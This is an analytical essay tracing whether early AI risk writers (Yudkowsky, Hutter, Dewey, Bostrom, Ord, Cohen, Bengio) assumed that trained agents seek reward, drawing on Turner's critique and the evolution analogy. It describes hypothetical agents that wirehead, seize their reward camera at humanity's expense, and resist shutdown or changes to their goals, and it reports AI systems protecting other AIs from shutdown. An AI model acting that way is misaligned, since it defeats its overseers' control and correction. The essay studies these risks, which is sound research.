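The draft supported the objection with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. In the longer version in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), they trained it on 100 photos, half of them with tanks, and it classified 100 new photos without a mistake. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. In the researchers' photos, the tanks had appeared on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky had never found a source for the story and said it might not be true, but his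 argument doesn't depend on it, because a set of examples always fits more than one rule, and those rules can give different answers for new cases.

In his first email, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He added that a superintelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of faces would not fool it. He later sharpened this argument in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

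Yudkowsky answered that telling things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. A computer can tell two photos apart by checking whether they are identical. To decide which of them counts as a smile, it needs a rule, and the photos don't contain one. There are 2^65,536 possible 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of labelled photos is consistent with a vast number of these divisions, and the one a learner settles on depends on how it generalizes. More computing power alone would not help. In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had been trained on the same tank photos.

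Hibbard had already changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he described two parallel learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize happiness, reinforced by human agreement, and the other would learn how to behave, reinforced by happiness. In his second email he withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger version, in which, for example, the machine kept relearning what humans look like and gave unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in the new version, because a machine could fill the world with tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and count this as agreement.

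In his last reply, Hibbard argued that people largely agree about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify humans as they do if agreeing with them reinforced its learning. He made a similar argument six years later, in a 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then led Yudkowsky's institute. He said that humans learn what other people value by living close to them, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same.

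Hibbard was right that a machine able to run a galaxy would probably know what people call a smile, since it would need to understand people and their concepts very well. But the rule that determines what the machine pursues could still differ from what it knows about people, just as a biologist can know exactly what genetic fitness is without wanting more of it. Hibbard argued only that the machine would have the right knowledge. He also needed to show that reinforcement for agreeing with humans would give it the right goal.

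### Whether the feared goal is reward

Yudkowsky feared a machine that would fill the galaxy with smiley faces. A machine that sought only reward would have little use for them, since it could set its reward to the highest value or hold a single picture in front of its camera. Faces beyond the reach of any camera would be useful only to a machine that valued the faces themselves. The goal he feared was therefore a learned category, the set of things the machine's training led it to count as smiles.

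One sentence in the emails fits this less neatly. On 6 June Yudkowsky wrote that once the AI was superintelligent it would be too late to correct it, because a vast number of smiley faces would outweigh people's "frantic frowns". The machine seems to be adding up good and bad signals, which sounds more like an interest in reward. But it still builds faces and does not tamper with the signal, so the sentence seems to make the same point loosely.

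*Magical Categories* describes a second disaster, in which the machine learns exactly the goal its makers specified, but they specified the wrong one. The machine's category matches Hibbard's idea of a human smile perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful, Yudkowsky argued, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

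Neither disaster requires the machine to want reward, so the strawman reply is correct on this point. The smiley faces are not evidence that Yudkowsky expected trained agents to wirehead.

### The step that utility language can hide

Hibbard's original design has two learners. People train a recognizer on examples of happy and unhappy faces, and the recognizer then reinforces the behaviour of a second, powerful machine. Yudkowsky objects that the recognizer may learn the wrong category. In *Magical Categories* he then imagines a novice who connects such a classifier to an expected utility maximizer and considers the job done. The machine's goal is now the category that the classifier learned.

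Whether this follows depends on how engineers connect the classifier to the machine. They could build a planner that predicts the results of each plan, runs the classifier on them and chooses the plan with the highest score. The machine would then pursue whatever the classifier scores highly, because its makers built it to do so. Part of Hibbard's article suggests such a design, since he wanted machines to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as their values.

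However, Hibbard also wrote of reinforcing behaviour, and if the powerful machine is a policy trained that way, the classifier only supplies its reward. As with the trash robot, many goals would fit the same history of rewards, and the machine might end up with conversation or praise as its goal if these regularly preceded smiles in training. Yudkowsky's argument about the tanks therefore applies to the machine as well as to the classifier, but in 2006 and 2008 he applied it only to the classifier. His 2004 sentence about an AI that "may acquire" a utility function is general enough to cover both, but he did not say which he had in mind.

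In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard explicitly equated an AI's motives with its reinforcement values. He described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates these motives from the AI's means of achieving them. If human happiness reinforces the machine's behaviour, then on his account the machine wants human happiness. This resembles the view that a reinforcement learner pursues reward by definition, except that Hibbard's machine is supposed to want what the reward measures, not the reward itself. Hibbard used this idea to argue that a machine could be safe. If this idea is wrong, his proposal loses its main support. Yudkowsky's warning loses only its prediction about smiley faces, since a machine with some other unintended goal could be just as dangerous.

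The same step matters less in writing about what goals an AI ought to have. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011), also circulated as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, returned to Hibbard's proposal and argued that a future worth having requires an AI with complicated values. Arbital's later *Complexity of value* takes the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake and argues that nobody could encode it in one page of Python code. This is a claim about how much a good goal has to contain, so it applies whether programmers write the goal down or training has to produce it.

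Later technical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often started from a given utility function. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues considered an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They tried to combine a function for ordinary work with one for shutting down, but none of their proposals met all the requirements. They wanted such a button because designers make mistakes when specifying goals. But their setup assumes that an agent will have the utility function its designers choose, and the paper does not explain how to train an agent to have it.

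This is a reasonable place to begin for an AI that people program. A chess program like Deep Blue chose its moves with a position-scoring function that its designers wrote. They could choose a bad function or make an error in the code, but the program used the function they wrote. Turner's criticism doesn't apply to a system like this because no training process was involved that could have produced a different function.

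Yudkowsky seems to have had such systems in mind. He told Hibbard that reinforcement learning, as he understood the term, was not adequate for intelligence and was "not the true Way". This counts against Loosemore's claim that all the scenarios depended on reinforcement learning. It also makes the early texts less informative about systems that do learn from reward. Their arguments about what an agent with a given goal will do can still apply to those systems, but only if training produces an agent that chooses by comparing outcomes and has a reasonably stable goal, which the texts give little reason to expect.

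In his first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody hands an AI its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." This is a good warning about a programmed AI, which will act on what the programmers wrote and not on what they meant. Applied to a trained policy, the same reasoning implies that the AI is the network and its weights, and that the code that computes the reward is outside it.

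## Writers who described learning agents as reward maximizers

Writers who discussed agents that learn from reward had to include reward in their arguments, while Yudkowsky and Omohundro could mostly leave it out. Turner's case against the early literature depends on the writers who included it. Several of them had in mind AIXI, a mathematical agent in which reward is part of the rule that selects each action. Whether they were mistaken depends largely on how far they extended conclusions about such agents to systems that people train.

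### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a model of a perfectly intelligent agent. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he describes a measure of intelligence based on how well an agent performs across a wide range of environments. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure.

At each step AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could be generating what it has seen. Simplified slightly, the rule in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* is to take the first action of the policy p that maximizes

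Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

The sum runs over every program q that would have produced the agent's observations and rewards so far, given its actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. V(p, q) is the total reward the agent would collect from now until a fixed horizon if it followed policy p in the environment that q describes. So AIXI calculates the reward each policy would earn in every environment that fits its experience, gives simpler environments more weight, and begins following the policy with the highest weighted total.

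Suppose AIXI controls the trash robot and only two programs fit its history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, reward comes from trash entering the bin. In the second, which is 16 bits long, reward comes from the button going down. (Real programs would be far longer.) AIXI gives the shorter program 64 times as much weight. Binning trash earns 1 a minute under both programs, because a person has always pressed the button when trash went in. If the robot presses the button itself, it earns 10 a minute under the second program and nothing under the first.

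- With one minute left, binning is worth 1 and pressing is worth 10 × 1/65, or about 0.15. The robot bins the trash.
- With 100 minutes left, binning throughout is worth 100. Trying the button for a minute and then doing whatever pays best is worth 1,000 × 1/65 + 99 × 64/65, or about 112.9. The robot tries the button.

If the reward arrives, the shorter program no longer fits the evidence and the robot gives up on trash. Nobody has to add curiosity to get this behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough.

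AIXI is therefore a reward maximizer by construction. It uses past rewards as evidence about the world and chooses actions by predicting future rewards. A policy trained with a policy gradient method doesn't need to predict rewards, because past rewards affect its actions through the changes they made to its weights. AIXI learns from experience which programs fit its observations and rewards, but its objective didn't come from training, and experience can't change it.

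The objective can also be replaced. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a general treatment of AIXI-like agents that maximize a utility function instead of reward, and cites several earlier proposals of the same kind. So even in this idealized setting, an agent pursues reward because its designer chose total reward as its objective.

No computer can run AIXI, because none can evaluate its sum over all programs. Hutter reports that approximations have learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and simplified poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance. He also writes that his theory lets people regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations" of the ideal. Turner rejects that step in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Claims about AIXI are true of an idealized agent, but they support predictions about trained systems only when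 combined with an argument that training moves those systems towards choosing as AIXI does.

### Delusion boxes and a definition

In 2011 two papers drew conclusions about safety from agents of this type. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four agents that each had an imagined "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. The agent that maximizes reward sets the box to show the highest reward, then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. The agent with a goal defined over its observations also uses the box, since it can show itself the observations that count as success. So does the agent that aims to predict its inputs correctly. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

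Ring and Orseau's result is conditional. If an agent chooses by expected reward and can alter its inputs, it will alter them. They called their first agent a reinforcement-learning agent, which may have encouraged readers to apply the result to all other agents called by that name. But the result does not depend much on reward, since their goal-seeking agent fails in the same way. Omohundro's second chess machine, which valued its counter, had the same weakness.

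In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey wrote that reinforcement learners "by definition, act to maximize their expected observed rewards". They might learn that serving human goals brings reward, but he did not think this would last once the agent was as intelligent as a human. His alternative keeps AIXI's method of prediction but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a function can assign no value to a history in which a robot holds down its reward button, however much reward that history contains. Dewey then let the agent be uncertain about which utility function is right and weigh the candidates by the evidence.

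Dewey's paper is the clearest early example of treating reward maximization as part of the definition of a reinforcement learner. This is partly defensible, because he defined a reinforcement learner by a formula like AIXI's, and agents that fit the formula do maximize reward. But he concluded that reinforcement learning will not work in practice as a way to maximize a utility function that the agent doesn't know at the start, and that conclusion covers a family of training methods, most of which don't fit his formula. Turner guessed that the paper was "nearly entirely wrong in its key claims", which seems too harsh, since the alternatives it proposed don't depend on the claim that reinforcement learners maximize reward. A writer who had relied on Dewey's argument conceded to Turner that the definition was a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern, and offered a different one, that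 training can never penalize a system for correctly modelling where its reward comes from.

Researchers could also take this view directly from the standard textbook. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes AIXI as "the traditional reinforcement learning agent" in its motivation, and supports this with Sutton and Barto's statement that the only purpose of estimating values is to achieve more reward. The paper rejects pure reinforcement learning for that reason and proposes that an agent should learn to value events and states of the world, with the reward function serving only to start that learning. This is fairly close to Turner's view of what reward is for, but in 2013 it looked like a departure from reinforcement learning, and Turner thinks it describes what reinforcement learning already does.

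### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more readers than any of these papers. One chapter compares ways of giving an AI good values and ends with a short verdict on each. Bostrom writes there that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He adds that such systems inherently tend to wirehead as they become more intelligent, and concludes that reinforcement learning looks unpromising.

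The verb "seeks" attributes a goal to the finished system, so the sentence is hard to read as shorthand for what the algorithm does. "Typically" allows for exceptions. Taken alone, the entry could be a loose definition or a prediction.

Bostrom gives his reasons in a longer passage of the chapter. He writes that learning algorithms often build up an evaluation function, which assigns a value to each situation or action. A program that learns backgammon, for example, gets better at judging positions. Bostrom argues that such a program is only learning how useful each position is for getting reward, not what to value. If such an agent can be said to have a final goal at all, that goal stays the same, and it is to maximize future reward, which consists of certain inputs from the environment. He concludes that wireheading is likely in any such agent that models the world well enough to think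 of it.

This passage is more careful than the summary. Bostrom says which algorithms he means, hedges about whether the agent has a goal at all, and makes wireheading depend on a capable world model. But because the learned values are estimates of future reward, he interprets reward as what the agent ultimately wants. This is the definition reading, and his prediction of wireheading relies on it. He doesn't consider here that the estimates might be wrong in new situations and leave the agent pursuing something else.

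For example, suppose the trash robot estimates the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It has learned that binning trash gives a reward of 1. It has never pressed the button, and its network happens to estimate a reward of 0.2 for doing so. It therefore bins the trash, even though pressing the button would give a reward of 10. If it then presses the button by accident, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward received, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × (10 − 0.2) = 1.18, and the robot now prefers the button. A robot that could predict the button's effect on its reward, and chose actions by that prediction, would prefer the button without having pressed it.

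Only this last robot clearly behaves as Bostrom expected, because it predicts the reward and acts on that prediction. The robot without a model might never find out what the button does. A third robot might have an excellent model of the world but evaluate the futures it predicts with a network that learned to rate clean floors highly. It would know exactly what the button does and still rate pressing it poorly. Bostrom's condition, a sophisticated world model, is therefore not enough to determine whether a robot will press the button.

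Even people sceptical of Turner's charge have tended to make an exception for *Superintelligence*. One commenter felt that no one really thinks an AI will care about literal reward, just as no one expects evolution to make people want to copy their DNA in test tubes, but then recalled that the book relied heavily on the idea. Another, explaining methods from the book to a fellow LessWrong user, described reinforcement learning as explicitly representing one terminal goal, "reward maximization". The same commenter insisted that minds in general need not maximize reward, and so evidently treated reinforcement learners as a special case.

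### Which algorithms Bostrom meant

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner bases his objection on the mathematics of PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and developers later used to train chatbots. As in the simpler update described earlier, reward roughly controls how much each action changes the model, and Turner sees nothing in this to imply that the trained system seeks reward. He adds that Bostrom "perfectly anti-predicts" which techniques turned out to be useful, since reinforcement learning from human feedback became one of the main ways to make language models behave as people want.

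The commenter tailcalled replied that Bostrom was not writing about algorithms of this kind. The longer passage describes learned evaluation functions, and backgammon is the classic example of temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts its estimate for one position towards its estimate for the next. Before hearing of policy gradients, tailcalled had known that method as the standard one. Training a chatbot on human ratings is also very different from what people used to mean by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts on its own in an environment and collects reward from it.

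The reply is right about the text, so "nonsense" is an unfair description. A system that chooses the action with the highest estimated future reward is much closer to seeking reward than a policy that past rewards have merely shaped. But the reply doesn't fully defend Bostrom's summary, which generalizes about the "range of different methods" for reinforcement learning problems. By 2014 that range had long included policy gradients. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the ancestor of PPO, in 1992, and in it, as in PPO, reward only scales the update. Bostrom's account of evaluation functions doesn't describe REINFORCE, a leading algorithm that anyone writing in 2014 could have known about.

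Another commenter thought Turner had misjudged the researchers of the 1990s when he asked sarcastically whether they had carefully analysed PPO before declaring that agents maximize reward. The commenter answered that they had a richer idea of reinforcement learning than people did in 2017, and hoped that systems would start from simple methods like REINFORCE and learn to model the world and plan. Williams, who introduced REINFORCE, was interested in using it to train parts of larger systems. The commenter couldn't think of anyone who had expected general intelligence from model-free learning alone. If that is right, a writer who assumed that advanced learners would plan was following the field's expectations, but would still have needed to show that they would plan for reward rather than for something else they had learned to value.

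Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, called Turner's essay "deeply confused". She reads Bostrom as describing a system that keeps learning while it operates and optimizes for long-term consequences. Bostrom's wording supports this reading, since the evaluation function in his passage is "continuously updated in light of experience" and the goal is future reward. Kosoy thinks an AI able to protect people from dangerous AIs would need both properties, so Bostrom had good reason to focus on them. She also thinks the usefulness of human feedback for today's weaker systems is irrelevant to his claim.

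Kosoy grants that deep learning often produces a policy that does not earn the most reward, but she argues that developers design these algorithms to maximize reward, and that if they would be dangerous when working perfectly, an unplanned deviation is unlikely to make them safe. She compares relying on such deviations to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because of errors in the equations. One reply was that wireheading might be an exception, since an agent that foresees what the reward would do to its values might avoid ever trying it, as many people avoid addictive drugs. Kosoy answered that this would only swap wireheading for some other failure. Her argument may well support Bostrom's conclusion that reinforcement learning looks unpromising, but not his reason, which was that the system will seek reward.

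A commenter who had worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI gave the most precise account of the mistake. The commenter argued that Bostrom had confused a policy that training has *optimized for* reward with one that is *optimal for* reward. An agent that takes over its reward channel, or wireheads, does get more reward than one that does its task, so the optimal policy does at least as well as wireheading. But training rarely finds the optimal policy. In the robot example, the optimal policy presses the button for a reward of 10, while a well-optimized one may keep binning trash for a reward of 1 indefinitely.

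The same commenter denied that people made the mistake because they didn't know how policy gradients work, and recalled being taught REINFORCE in 2016 or 2017 with a drawing of trajectories that gain or lose weight according to their reward. The commenter gave three other reasons why people moved from "optimized" to "optimal". Ideal agents are easier to reason about. Optimal behaviour seemed a better guide to powerful future systems than the weak systems of the day. And the most celebrated programs of the mid-2010s, such as DeepMind's Atari and Go players, did contain a part that searched for high-value actions. The commenter was describing 2017 and 2018, after Bostrom wrote, but the first two reasons would have applied equally in 2014. They suggest that some early writers used reward maximization as a deliberate idealization and then forgot that it was one.

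### Whether AlphaZero pursues reward

Part of this argument relied on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to its earlier Go programs, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search explores possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and picks a move based on those evaluations. The only reward is the result of the game.

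Turner denied that this makes reward the program's target. The search mostly optimizes the network's estimates, which could track something that correlated with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would call such a system reward-driven if most of its skill came from searching over reward directly, but AlphaZero still plays extremely well without the search.

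The commenter who had defended the researchers of the 1990s called the network a cache for the search. Given enough time, the search reaches the ends of games, where the true results correct any mistakes in the network's estimates. If capturing a piece leads to a loss, the program stops trying to capture it. Programs of this type were known for giving up territory when ahead, because a narrow, safe win scores the same as a large one. The commenter added that the program would be "very pleased to lose" if losing brought a higher reward.

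Winning and receiving reward are the same event in an ordinary game, and neither side separated them. One could separate them by changing the scoring after training, so that a loss counts as 1 and a win as 0, without retraining the network. AlphaZero would then start losing on purpose if its search was deep enough to reach the ends of games, but it would keep playing to win if its search was shallow and relied on the network. Both descriptions of AlphaZero are therefore partly right, and how accurate each one is depends on how much the program searches. AlphaZero would not tamper with its score in either case, because the model it searches contains only board positions and legal moves. Bostrom's agent needs a model that also includes its own reward channel.

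Turner argued more broadly that direct search for reward had not worked at scale. tailcalled offered DreamerV3, a 2023 system that learns a model of its environment, as a closer match than a chatbot to Bostrom's description. The example does not fully support either side. DreamerV3 uses its model to simulate experience and trains a policy on the rewards it predicts there, but the policy then chooses actions directly, without searching for the plan with the most reward.

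### Reward functions as goals

Later authors often used "reward function" to mean whatever an AI wants. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The Precipice* (2020), a widely read book on existential risk. Ord presents reinforcement learning combined with deep learning as a leading route to general AI, and describes agents that become very good at steering the world into states that earn high reward. He argues that nobody knows how to put human values into a reward function. He adds that an agent with the wrong one would resist being switched off or having its reward function changed, because it could foresee getting less of what it currently finds rewarding.

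That last argument doesn't fit an agent that wants reward itself. If engineers offered to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward, a pure reward maximizer would welcome the change. Ord's agent refuses because it judges the future by its present standard, as Omohundro's first chess machine did. So Ord was describing a utility maximizer and calling its utility function a reward function. His text fits Hibbard's variant of the definition reading, in which the agent wants what the reward measures. Ord's warnings about resources and self-protection would apply to any agent with a stable goal, but he takes for granted that the goal will match the reward function.

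One critic of Ord's book objected that humans often follow habits or settle for an outcome that is good enough, so Ord had no right to assume that an AI would maximize its reward. The critic questioned the assumption that an AI would maximize, rather than the assumption that its goal would be reward. A defender replied by asking the critic to imagine waking up with the power to edit one's own brain. A person annoyed about impulse purchases in a computer game would weaken the urge to make them, and after a documentary about pig farming would strengthen the resolve not to eat pork. Over time, such edits might remove everything that interfered with one goal, until that goal dominated. The defender presented this as one reason to expect an AI "trying to maximize a reward". But the dominant goal could be anything, and the defender said it would be very hard to predict. The story therefore fails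 as an argument for reward maximization, though it may be a decent argument for maximization of some kind. Neither the critic nor the defender distinguished the two in 2020.

### Cohen and colleagues, and Bengio

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne were much more explicit in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent's experience is consistent with reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so and then secure its control over the camera, at humanity's expense.

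The AIXI robot that tried its button with 100 minutes left made the same calculation. In a forum comment, Cohen explained that the agent could find the intended hypothesis quite a bit more plausible and the other would still be worth testing, provided that the test required little sacrifice and the agent had a long horizon. In some settings, such as chess, he expected the intended hypothesis to be so much simpler that the agent would not run the test. He also warned that he used the word "reward" in an unusual way. His agent starts out uncertain whether its reward is the physical signal or whatever the supervisor is hoping for.

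Turner was not quite right to describe the paper as a very strong version of the view that policies maximize reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. Cohen and his colleagues' conclusion depends on several stated assumptions, including that the agent plans towards a goal it infers from its rewards. The paper therefore belongs under the condition reading, whether or not real systems will meet the conditions. Cohen also knew of the objection that trained models need not want reward, which Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers.

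The paper reached a larger audience through Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had turned to AI safety. Turner attended a talk Bengio gave in December 2023. He reported that Bengio claimed "very strongly and confidently" that trained policies would maximize reward by default, cited Cohen's paper, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to back down, in a way that didn't fit his own slides.

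In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) recommended Cohen's paper and described an AI that takes control of a keyboard to give itself "plus ones" and then has a reason to stop people from interfering. He made this conditional on the AI understanding reward as the pressing of the key, and called it "a kind of cartoon scenario". When an audience member asked how likely reinforcement learning was to produce an agent that maximizes reward, he answered, "Right now, I would say not." He said he didn't know about systems one, three or five years away.

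The questioner then pointed out that Cohen's results don't apply unless the network already cares about reward. (The transcript doesn't name the questioner, but the objection is Turner's, so it was very probably him.) Bengio replied that having something to maximize was the whole point of maximizing. He asked, "You don't think that RL maximizes reward?" On hearing "No", he said he didn't understand and suggested continuing later. So Turner was right that Bengio was incredulous, but Bengio didn't make the strong, confident claim aloud, although the transcript doesn't reproduce the wording of his slides. Another commenter suggested that Turner had been talking about what the policy wants and Bengio about what training increases. Turner rejected this, but it fits Bengio's question well, because he asked about "RL" and not about the trained agent. Bengio's prepared remarks were conditional, and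 his off-the-cuff reply came closer to the definition reading.

In later talks, Bengio emphasized other dangers more. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, concentrated on self-preservation and deception in AI agents and proposed building systems without goals to monitor them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reinforcement learning leads to instrumental goals and "potentially also reward hacking", and that both theory and experiments support this. He gave equal attention to the earlier stage in which models learn to imitate human text and, he believes, pick up human drives. As an example, he said that AI systems have acted to protect other AI systems from being shut down, which he finds hard to explain by reward hacking or instrumental goals. He said that nobody, including him, can guarantee that current approaches will fail, but that he would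 find even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

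## The evolution analogy and the argument of "AGI Ruin"

People who reject the step from "trained on reward" to "wants reward" usually point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, but hardly anyone has that as a goal. Yudkowsky used this example in *AGI Ruin*, a list published in June 2022. Turner used it in his own essay a month later, and subsequently criticized the list's treatment of reward. Both agreed that evolution had not produced people who pursue genetic fitness, but they disagreed about how much this reveals about AI and whether Yudkowsky had applied the lesson consistently.

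### What selection favoured and what people want

The analogy starts from an argument about biology:

1. Natural selection spreads genes according to one measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts genes passed on through relatives as well as through children. A child carries half of a person's genes and a niece or nephew about a quarter, so helping a sister to raise two extra children counts for as much as having one more child of one's own.
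2. This process produced human beings, who have goals and make plans to achieve them.
3. Their goals are mostly things like food, sex, friends and status. Many people use contraception, which gives them sex without the children that explain why the desire for sex spread.
4. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce an agent that pursues other things.

One true case is enough to establish this conclusion, but it doesn't show that selection usually turns out this way or that the resulting goals end up far from what selection favoured. Most of the later disagreement is about those stronger claims.

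Yudkowsky made the biological argument in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which draws on work by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the calories they most needed, but now it leads them to ice cream. Yudkowsky wrote that someone deliberately pursuing genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies because they inherited a taste for sweet things, and they act on it whether or not it still helps them reproduce.

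He compared this with a screwdriver. Its designer wanted a tool for turning screws, but a Phillips-head screwdriver will not change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose was only in the designer's mind. In the same way, a taste bud exists because ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children, but nothing in the taste bud refers to having children.

Yudkowsky added a detail that became important later, that a taste bud is a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. It makes the organism want more food like what it has just eaten, but doesn't itself obtain food. So selection shapes a person's wants in two stages. Selection built a system of internal rewards, and over a lifetime those rewards shape what the person wants.

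In *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same period, he asked why humans evolved any motives other than fitness, given that human brains can work out how a behaviour leads to descendants. Part of his answer was that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, so evolution could not have attached a motive to an idea that no ancestor had. This explanation makes sense for humans but is much less reassuring about a machine that has read about its own training.

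### When people applied the point to AI

*Adaptation-Executers* is about organisms and does not discuss AI. Yudkowsky had applied the same distinction to software in 2001, but only in a thought experiment about chess programs evolved through random mutation.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, applied the human example to AI in a message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, on 31 December 2003. Its subject line was "'friendly' humans?" In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, Dai recalled that the message went mostly unnoticed and that he forgot about it too. Years later, at a MIRI workshop, he heard people discussing outer alignment (whether the training target matches what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues the training target), and thought this was new. He thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

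Other evidence fits that date. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* lists Dai's message, an Arbital article "probably" from 2016, and two posts that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. An "optimization daemon" was an optimizer that arises inside another system under heavy optimization pressure, as humans arose from natural selection. The wiki described the worry that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would itself exert this pressure and produce daemons. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, a revised version of the same entry, instead describes a training process such as gradient descent producing a learned model with its own goal. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The revised wording follows the 2019 report on learned optimizers, and the analogy applies directly to training only in this form.

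It is unclear when Yudkowsky first applied the lesson to trained AI. He had drawn the distinction for programs by 2001 and for organisms by 2007, so he cannot have thought that selection produces, by definition, an agent that pursues whatever was selected for. But in about 2016 the application to AI training was new to Dai, who was well placed to know what people around MIRI were saying. That suggests early AI risk writers did not commonly make the point, even if several would have agreed with it at once.

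### Turner's use of the analogy

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner also used evolution against the argument that training will produce reward maximizers because it selects for high reward. If this reasoning were valid, he argued, one could replace "reward" with "genetic fitness" and prove that people pursue genetic fitness, which they don't. He wrote that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward maximizers, selection alone would have been too weak a reason to expect it.

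When Turner replied to Yudkowsky in January 2023, he gave evolution much less weight. Yudkowsky had called it the only known case in which training on a simple target failed to produce an agent that pursues that target. Turner pointed out that every human childhood is another case, which makes billions of them, because the brain has reward circuitry and people grow up to care about things other than reward. Brains also learn as AIs do in training, through many small local updates from both prediction and reinforcement. Turner argued that in nearly every respect in which brains differ from AI, evolution differs from AI more.

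He can consistently hold both positions, because a single counterexample, even an unusual one, refutes a supposedly general rule, while a forecast has to be based on a case that resembles the one being forecast.

The brain supports Turner's argument less clearly than evolution does. Almost nobody pursues genetic fitness, but plenty of people pursue pleasure, and some become addicted to drugs. In a footnote to his 2022 essay, Turner guessed that most people about to eat a pizza would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. A reward maximizer would make the same choice. But Turner also said he didn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. And someone who would give up a pizza for the pleasure of eating it may well refuse to give up a friend or a child for the pleasure of their company. Still, Turner called the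 fact that some humans strongly value reward the best remaining evidence that trained agents might. If the brain is a better analogy than evolution, we should probably expect training to produce some interest in reward alongside other goals, as Turner predicted.

### Whether humans really failed at fitness

Some critics deny that evolution failed. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. By this measure, evolution did far better after producing an intelligent species than before.

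*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026) also argues that selection favours the spread of heritable traits, whatever molecules encode them. If it favoured larger numbers of DNA molecules, organisms would make spare copies of their genomes in every cell, since this would take few resources, but they don't. Many people do want children who resemble them, or at least a future with people like themselves in it. The essay concludes that humans are somewhat aligned with fitness, and it speculates that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left less time for building the industrial civilization that let the population grow so large.

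A commenter replied that nobody could measure that last claim, whereas births are easy to count. By that measure, the commenter said, humans do far better than chance but far worse than they could.

Cannell measures results, but the analogy is about motives. A species can spread across the planet because its members want food, company and safety, none of which is fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares separated two claims. The first is that humans don't literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other values. The second is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares expected the first claim to be uncontroversial and thought the second was more open to argument. Population figures are relevant only to the second claim, where they are somewhat reassuring,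 provided people keep having children when they can easily avoid it.

### Whether evolution resembles training

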